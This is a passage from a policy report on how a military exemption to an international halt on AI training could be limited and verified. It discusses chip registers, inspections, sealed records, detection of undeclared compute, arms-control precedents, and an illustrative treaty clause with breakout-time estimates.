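Suppose inspectors check a base that has declared 2,000 chips in ten halls. The host covers the network equipment and turns off the screens. The inspectors pick three halls at random, count the chips and compare the serial numbers with the register. They also read a sealed electricity meter for the whole building, since 1,000 extra chips in another hall would raise consumption by about half. These steps are enough to check the register but not the size of a training run, because the inspectors don't learn what the chips do.

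No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser loses face if the inspectors find nothing. New START's inspections needed no accusation, and both sides used their full quotas. A halt should therefore give each party a yearly quota of routine visits to the other parties' exempt military sites, and reserve challenge inspections for undeclared sites.

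The MIRI draft also allows challenge inspections, up to 20 a year in any one country. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, compared with as many as 108 hours after the inspectors' arrival under the chemical convention. The shorter limit is sensible because the 10,000-chip state could perform 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 108 hours. However, the draft's consensus voting rule is not sensible, because it would let the United States and China each veto inspections of their own bases. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The parties should adopt that rule, or at least deny a vote to the state under suspicion.

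#### Biodefence: reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but allows defensive research, which can look very similar to weapons research. Since 1987 its parties have exchanged yearly reports on biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. For most of that time, fewer than half of the parties submitted a report, and no international body checks the reports.

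The Soviet Union took part from the start while running a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1992 Russia admitted the programme's existence. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small production plant made from commercial parts. The US government said the work was defensive and legal, but it had left the projects out of its yearly reports.

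Negotiators had spent several years on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would expose biodefence and business secrets without catching cheats. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that disputes over export controls also contributed to the failure.

The yearly reports are somewhat useful because other governments can learn from them whom to ask, and a false report can later embarrass the government that filed it. But they did not reveal the largest violation of the convention, and other states still had to guess about American research that may have been innocent. An AI exemption with reports but no inspections would probably do no better.

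#### Troop exercises: staying just under the threshold

The Vienna Document is a political agreement among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Under its 2011 version, states agreed to announce any exercise with at least 9,000 troops 42 days ahead, and to invite observers if there are at least 13,000. Both duties can also apply to exercises with fewer troops if they involve enough tanks or artillery.

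In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held an exercise called Zapad ("West") and declared about 12,700 troops, 300 below the Vienna Document's threshold for observers. Western estimates of the true number ranged from about 40,000 to 100,000. Much of the gap arose because the document counts only the troops in one exercise under a single operational command, and Russia treated other drills it ran at the same time as separate. The document also waives the 42 days' notice for exercises that begin without warning to the troops. Belarus voluntarily invited some observers, but neither they nor the small teams that the document allows to inspect for 48 hours could count soldiers across western Russia.

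The AI version of this dispute would be about whether several training runs were really one. A rule that counts all the computing that contributes to the same parameters would settle most such cases in law, but inspectors can apply it only to runs they know about. This is another reason to have armed forces report every run, even those below 10^22 FLOP. Civilian laboratories would find this tedious, but an exempt programme has few listed projects and could automate the reports.

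The document also has a procedure for asking about unusual military activity. Ukraine used it in February 2022 to demand an explanation for the Russian forces near its border. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed and invaded less than two weeks later. Ukraine could not compel an answer under the procedure, although Russia's failure to give one was a warning.

### The American national-security exclusion

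An additional protocol is an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do. The United States signed one in 1998, and it took effect in 2009. Under Article 1, the protocol does not apply where it would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. The United States decides which cases these are. A separate paragraph lets the United States use managed access at such places, so it can open part of a site instead of refusing access altogether.

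The exclusion does little harm to nuclear safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so inspectors do not need to establish that it has no nuclear weapons. The United States accepted the protocol largely to show other countries that it would bear some of the same burdens.

In an AI halt, the same exclusion would cover the programmes that the other parties most want to see. It might also enlarge the exemption, because a government could refuse to report almost any large training run by calling it significant for national security. Congress has written such a protection into ordinary law too. The 1998 act that implements the chemical convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A halt should copy the paragraph on managed access and leave out the exclusion. The parties should also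 review one another's implementing laws before the agreement takes effect, since a domestic veto could undo the treaty's inspection rights.

### How a report can help an enemy

If a register is detailed enough to check, a rival can learn from it how quickly a state could train a large model and which buildings to destroy to prevent it. This danger is especially plain in the MIRI draft, because Article XII would allow parties, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb AI hardware that another state was using to pursue superintelligence. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips are easier to disable when they are in a few declared places.

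Inspectors have also served as cover for spies. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission searched Iraq for banned weapons. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that Iran had declared to the IAEA, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency the following month. The attackers already knew where those sites were, so the declarations probably made little difference to the bombing, but a defence ministry that saw this will be slower to declare anything.

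Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses complicates arms control. Daley summarises their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or germs, and an inspector who checks it may see valuable industrial processes. Daley puts AI computing between the two, because a cluster of thousands of chips is conspicuous but can serve a company, an intelligence agency and an army.

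Daley's main argument is that fear of spying and demands for access increase each other. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, and the remaining uncertainty gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access. Better AI analysis can make this worse, because it can extract more secrets from harmless-looking data, including data that a rival stored years earlier.

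No measurement can settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, during US-Soviet talks on banning all nuclear tests, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides banned tests everywhere except underground, where verifying a ban would have required the inspections.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours a strong nuclear deterrent, raises a more basic objection. It argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, a general-purpose technology in which rivals compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is right about capability, which inspectors cannot count, but chips are easier to count because they have serial numbers and a few companies make nearly all of them. A halt that limits chips and training compute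 can therefore use some of the methods developed for weapons, as long as nobody treats the count as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

### Reporting less and proving more

#### Aggregate figures

The simplest way to protect secrets is to report only totals. An army could state each year how many chips it has and how many FLOP it used for training, without listing sites or runs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a verification scheme may be reasonable for data such as aggregate road traffic but impractical for state secrets.

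Inspectors can't verify a total by itself, so the detailed records have to be kept somewhere they can reach. Frequent totals also give rivals information about the army's research. If the army's cumulative training compute rises from 4.0 to 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP in a day, a rival can work out that it used 9 × 10^23 FLOP that day, and a year of such figures shows when its research sped up or slowed down. To limit this, the army could publish only a yearly total and give the daily figures to the technical body in sealed form.

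#### Sealed records

A sealed record commits a state to a statement without revealing it. The state writes down, for example, the location of a site and the number of chips there. A standard formula turns this entry into a short code called a hash. Changing a single character in the entry produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the entry from the hash. The state hands over the hash and keeps the entry. If inspectors later issue a challenge, the state shows them the entry, and they check that it produces the same hash.

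If a state hashed only the chip count, a rival could hash every number up to 100,000 in less than a second and look for a match. The state therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar scheme for nuclear declarations in 2019, using North Korea as their example. It would let a government commit to a complete list of sites at the start and reveal them one at a time.

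Suppose a state seals entries for 40 military sites, and each year inspectors open five entries at random and visit those sites. If the state has understated its chips at four of the sites, the inspectors have a 43% chance of visiting at least one of them in the first year and an 89% chance over four years. If it has understated them at only one site, the chances are 12.5% and 41%. Each year the rival learns about five sites instead of 40. If a satellite finds a military data centre, the state can also open the entry for that building to show that it had been declared, and keep the other entries sealed.

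Sealing shows that an entry has not changed since the state wrote it, but the entry could have been false from the start, so inspectors still have to count chips. To check what the chips did, they could use the gateway proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which would seal a cluster's traffic in the same way. If an auditor challenged any part of the traffic, the operator would send the original data to a secure facility for checking. The gateway would tap the optical fibres with passive splitters, so neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. In June 2026 the design had got as far as a cost estimate for a demonstration device, roughly that of employing a small team of engineers for a few months. An army might still refuse a challenge if the traffic included its operational orders, so the parties would have to agree on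 the secure facility first.

#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. An army could prove that the figures in its sealed records add up to less than 10^25 FLOP without disclosing any of them. Proofs about sums are quick, and some digital currencies already use them to hide the amounts in payments. Proving that a large training run took place exactly as described is far harder and would take many times more computing than the run itself. In both cases, the proof is reliable only if the records match what the real chips did.

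That link is the least mature part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness and finds that those a treaty would need most are still in research and development. They include on-chip meters that count FLOP, proofs of training, and off-switches built into the hardware. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sets out six layers of verification but concludes that states could not confidently rely on them until research had made significant progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chip-based monitoring that could resist a capable state, and think less secure versions could be ready within months. Harack and colleagues reached their five-year estimate for data-centre rules even though they assumed armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret purposes.

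Daley would require that the inspected state be able to check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but not in a whole system under attack by a government. Daley also proposes that the parties test their methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, so an AI group would have to work in much shorter cycles.

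Sealed registers and managed access are ready enough to use in a halt signed in 2026, and neither depends on new chips. Proofs about what happened inside a training run are not ready, so a clause that relied on them would leave military training unchecked for several years.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

These methods all check what a state has declared. They don't show whether other governments would notice a site missing from the register. The table combines estimates from Scher and colleagues with those from Koopmanschap and Barten, and assumes the state is making no special effort to hide the site. The training times assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

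| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Could other states find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | Very likely |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months | Likely |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Uncertain |
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | Unlikely |
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years | Very unlikely |

Large sites stand out because of their cooling equipment and power supply. The figure of 10,000 chips rests mainly on one test, in which software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than open research. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is trying to hide it.

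Sales records give a rough upper bound. Of about 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents in one place could still complete a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in six days. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The parties would do well to reconcile the sales records before signing, while chip makers still have them and governments have a reason to cooperate.

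Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. They also run day and night, unlike most businesses. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use that much power on average, and very few of the larger ones use it so steadily. Electricity companies have found comparable loads before. One company in British Columbia cut power theft by illegal cannabis growers by more than 80%, and Parshall estimates that each of those sites drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. Grid data would not settle every case, so inspectors would also have to visit buildings. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is close to the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace-safety agency makes each year.

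These results are encouraging for a government looking for private clusters on its own territory. They help much less against a government hiding a military site, because that government controls the grid records and decides who may enter its bases. Foreign inspectors would need direct access to the meters, and few states would let them map the power network.

Small undeclared sites also become more dangerous as training methods improve. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need 16 years to match a frontier run with the methods available at signature. After two years of progress, it would need 21 months if *g* is 3, and 58 days if *g* is 10. The parties would have to find smaller sites each year to keep the same warning time.

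People may then be the best source. Even a closely guarded project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and Scher and colleagues note that insiders may be the only way for other states to learn what happens in a military facility. Their draft would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including public officials and contractors, by forbidding criminal charges against them and requiring the parties to offer them asylum. A soldier or a contractor with a security clearance would normally commit a serious crime by telling a foreign body about a secret site. A military exemption should therefore state that national secrecy laws do not apply when someone reports undeclared chips or training runs to the technical body. Defence ministries will dislike this more than almost any other rule on reporting, and soldiers may not trust the promise of protection.

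## Combining the limits in one clause

One clause can set a compute ceiling, bar large new models, fix an end date and require reporting. The text below is an illustration written for this report, and no government has proposed it. It relies on definitions and bodies from the MIRI draft, including the technical body and the list of approved training methods.

| Military exemption (illustrative text) | Reason |
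|---|---|
| 1. This exemption covers only the sites and projects listed in Annex A. All other training in a Party's territory or under its control is subject to the halt, irrespective of who carries it out or pays for it. No Party may add AI chips to a listed site. | A government cannot exempt a laboratory by moving it into the defence ministry, or use the exemption to accumulate chips. |
| 2. Armed forces may run the models listed in Annex B and any model they train under this Article. | Existing models can do much of an army's staff work, and running them changes no parameters. |
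| 3. At listed sites, they may fine-tune each Annex B model with up to 10^23 FLOP in total, counted from the date of signature. | A running total prevents an army from splitting one large modification into many small ones. |
| 4. At listed sites, they may train new models with up to 10^24 FLOP each, without another Party's approval and without showing it the data. After one year, this limit and the civilian limit both fall to 10^23 FLOP. | The army may keep its data secret but may not train larger models than a company can, and the cut offsets a tenfold improvement in methods. |
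| 5. All training at a Party's listed sites, including inference that produces training data, may use at most 10^25 FLOP in the first year and 10^24 FLOP in the second. It may use only methods on the approved list. | A yearly total limits the small experiments from which a laboratory could learn to build a prohibited model. |
| 6. Each Party sends the technical body a sealed register of its chips every 90 days and its training compute every day. Inspectors may visit five listed sites a year, of their own choosing, under managed access, and may read the training code there. | Inspectors can test the figures without learning about every site or seeing the army's data. |
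| 7. If a report is more than seven days late, or a Party refuses a visit, training at its listed sites stops until it complies. | Other states do not have to prove a violation or win a vote first. |
| 8. This exemption ends two years after signature unless two thirds of the Parties, including most of those with no listed site, vote to renew it. No run may start in the final two months. | Two years is too short to match the old frontier under a constant ceiling if *g* is 10, and states with exempt programmes cannot renew them on their own. |

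The exemption gives armed forces only secrecy and freedom from a rival's veto, so it is smaller than it looks. If *g* is 10, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of the first year is equivalent to one of 10^25 FLOP at signature, or 2% of a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A defence ministry might ask for 10^25 FLOP per model instead, which would raise that share to 20%.

### Five versions for one state

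The table applies five possible exemptions to the state with 10,000 chips, assuming that *g* is 10. The ceiling-only version keeps the clause's first-year limits on new models and total training and never lowers them. The end-date-only version is a blanket exemption that lasts two years. At signature, breakout would take 19 months in every version that prohibits large runs from the start, so the table gives the breakout time two years after signature.

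| Version | Permitted training a year (FLOP) | Years to match the old frontier | Breakout time after two years | Main remaining leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket exemption | 3 × 10^26 | 1.0 | None needed | All military training, plus relabelled civilian work |
| Ceiling only | 10^25 | 2.7 | 6 days | Better methods and unreported runs |
| Deployment and fine-tuning only | 3 × 10^26, in jobs of up to 10^23 | 3.7 | 6 days | Thousands of separate fine-tuning jobs |
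| End date only | 3 × 10^26 until the date | 1.0 | None needed | A rush to train before the date |
| All combined, with reporting | 10^25, then 10^24 | Not within the term | 6 days, or 8 months if *g* is only 1.5 | Undeclared sites and better methods |

Under a blanket exemption, the state's best plan is to improve its methods for seven months and then train for five. That run would be worth

10^(7/12) × 5/12 × 3.15 × 10^26 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

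at signature, which is one frontier run. With only an end date, the state can improve its methods for 19 months and train for the last five. The result is worth 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or ten frontier runs, and the army still has the model after the exemption ends.

The catch-up formula gives the times for the two capped versions. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is 500 times smaller than the frontier run, so catching up takes ln(500)/ln(10), or 2.7 years. The fine-tuning limit is 5,000 times smaller than the frontier run, so catching up takes 3.7 years. In the breakout case, two years of progress reduce the compute needed to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips perform 10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes 5 × 10^5 seconds, or about six days.

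A per-model limit on fine-tuning doesn't limit the total. The state could run about 3,150 jobs of 10^23 FLOP every year, restarting from the original model each time. No single model would become very large, but the laboratory would learn a great deal about reinforcement learning. The combined clause therefore also caps the yearly total.

These times apply to a state that starts without a frontier model. A state with one on the list can run it from the first day, so the concern is how far fine-tuning can take the model beyond the old frontier. After two years with *g* = 10, the permitted 10^23 FLOP would be equivalent to 10^25 FLOP at signature. xAI apparently used about 25 times that amount on reinforcement learning for Grok 4.

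#### Other rates of progress

Recent estimates of *g* still differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running open models at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 3.22 a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), excluding hardware improvements. Ho and colleagues also compared individual pairs of models and found gains between 2 and 400, with a median of about 10, but they consider that method quite unreliable.

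| *g* | Blanket or end date only: years to match | Ceiling only: years to match | Fine-tuning only: years to match | Best new model under the combined clause, as a share of a frontier run | Breakout time after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 15 | 21 | 0.3% | 8 months |
| 3 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 0.6% | 2 months |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2% | 6 days |
| 60 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 72% | 4 hours |

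A constant ceiling of 10^24 FLOP fails within two years if *g* is above √500, or about 22. With the scheduled cut, the clause fails only if *g* is above √5,000, or about 71. MIRI's forecast of catch-up progress was 20 and its highest measurement was 60, so the cut could determine whether the clause lasts its full term.

The chip stock matters much more under some versions of the exemption than others. With 100,000 chips, a state under a blanket exemption would match the old frontier in less than two months. Under the combined clause, it could train no more than the state with fewer chips, but its breakout time would be one-tenth as long.

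### How the limits depend on each other

Other states cannot check compliance with a ceiling unless they receive reports. The first-year allowance takes up only 3% of the state's chip time, and the rest goes to running finished models. If the state trained three times as much as allowed, training would still take less than a tenth of its chip time, and its electricity use would hardly change. If the clause required reports but set no ceiling, other governments would learn that an army was training a frontier model but would have no right to object.

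An end date does not limit the work done before it. With *g* = 10, an end date alone would have to fall within a year of signature to stop the state from matching the old frontier, and few defence ministries would want an exemption that short. Adding a compute ceiling makes a longer exemption tolerable, and the end date limits how long a ceiling that was set too high stays in force.

A rule that permits only deployment and fine-tuning leaves the chips in place. If the state kept just the 2,300 chips it needs to run its models, breakout after two years would take 25 days instead of six with *g* = 10, or nine months instead of two with *g* = 3. The illustrative clause's biggest weakness is that it freezes the number of chips but doesn't reduce it. It only freezes the number because an army would probably refuse to give up three quarters of its stock for a two-year exemption.

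The research rule could preserve more breakout time than the freeze, but it depends on inspectors reading the training code. An army could accept this more easily than inspection of its data, since code for an approved method contains few military secrets. Inspectors would still have trouble proving that nobody was testing better methods at an undeclared site.

Shorter breakout times also require faster reports. Gan gives a formula for the monitoring needed to keep the chance of a successful secret breakout below a chosen level. If the other parties have *w* months to respond and will tolerate a 10% chance, inspectors must discover cheating at an average rate of at least

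ln(1/0.1)/*w* ≈ 2.3/*w* times a month.

At signature, *w* is 19 months, so discovery can take up to eight months on average. After two years, it must take no more than four weeks if *g* is 3, or two and a half days if *g* is 10. A register that arrives every 90 days would be adequate at first but far too slow by the end, so the clause also requires daily figures. These times also assume the other parties can respond immediately.

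### What rivals would accept

In late 2026, the most likely outcome is no ceiling. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slower pace as "fearmongering" and that Trump has shown no interest. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The two governments do have a dialogue, and Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that its next exchange was due by November.

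Experts disagree about whether that dialogue should discuss limits. Brookings quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings objects that this would treat the talks as an arms-control negotiation. The analyst Paul Triolo expects something closer to a crisis-management mechanism, which would need no ceiling.

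Most American proposals try to preserve the country's lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing that lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and supports coordination with China only if export controls on chips continue. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) replies that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib think the United States should use the threat of throttling China's progress to obtain a mutual deal.

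#### Equal or proportional

Suppose the leading state's armed forces have 40,000 chips and its rival's have 10,000. With ceilings proportional to existing compute, the leader could train models with four times its rival's compute. Its exempt programme would reach any given capability seven months earlier if *g* is 10, and 15 months earlier if *g* is 3. Each renewal would preserve that advantage.

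The country with the most compute has an obvious reason to favor proportional ceilings, which would preserve its lead. Anthropic says democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, and an American government would not want to negotiate it away. But proportional ceilings also reward states for buying chips before they sign. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), The Information estimates that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If the baseline included chips on order, the American share would keep growing during the negotiations.

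Unequal limits have caused resentment before. Japan sought parity with the United States before it left the Washington Naval Treaty. In 1972 the first SALT agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States. Congress asked that future treaties set equal limits, and SALT II did.

Equal ceilings would do surprisingly little to weaken the leader's position. A yearly allowance of 10^25 FLOP is less than 1% of what its 40,000 chips could do in a year and 3% of what the rival's 10,000 could do, so neither army would be short of chips for permitted training. The leader would also keep its better models and, when the agreement is signed, could break out in under five months, compared with 19 months for its rival.

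China would notice that last advantage and ask for more chips, and the United States would have a good reason to refuse, because a fairer distribution of chips would make the agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

One possible compromise is to give both sides the same caps on training and on the number of chips at exempt sites. Each side might keep 2,300 chips there and move the rest to sites under the halt's normal monitoring. The leading side would still have more chips in total, but neither army would control a large stock at its exempt sites. Equal military ceilings therefore seem much more likely to last than proportional ones.

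Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than the compute ceiling. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside laboratory staff, question them and examine the hardware. Gan describes Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. During the pause, all training takes place in audited clusters and research is transparent. Secret military training would conflict with both proposals. A two-year exemption would come up for renewal twice during Plan A's pause, giving each government two chances to reconsider it.

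Public opinion may help with a general slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But people who want slower progress at home may still object to letting China's army do as much AI training as their own.

### Signs that the clause is failing

The parties should agree before signing on what would count as a warning sign, because afterwards each government will have a programme to defend. Several of these signs would appear in the reports.

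- Requests for exempt status rise or stay level. With *g* = 10, a state that asks for 10^25 FLOP again in the second year is asking for ten times as much in effect.
- Corrections keep going up. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true figure, so the chance that five in a row all raise the total is about 3%.
- Reports arrive late. After two years of progress, 30 days of unreported training by the 10,000-chip state would be worth nearly half a frontier run if *g* is 3, and five frontier runs if *g* is 10.
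- Runs cluster just below the ceiling, as Russia's declared troop numbers did in 2017. If nearly every run uses more than 95% of the limit, the army may be dividing larger projects into legal pieces.
- Companies move engineers and data centres into exempt projects while their civilian research shrinks.
- Inspectors see less on each visit because the host covers more equipment or postpones more often.
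- Parties renew the exemption with the same projects and the same justification each time.

Any of these signs can have an innocent cause, such as a new war that leads to more requests or a software fault that delays a report. The technical body could publish how many requests, corrections, late reports and postponed visits each party had each year without revealing what the projects do. States that can't see the confidential reports would then have some evidence when they vote on renewal. If a party showed two or more signs in one year, its allowance could be halved until inspectors had visited every site on its list.
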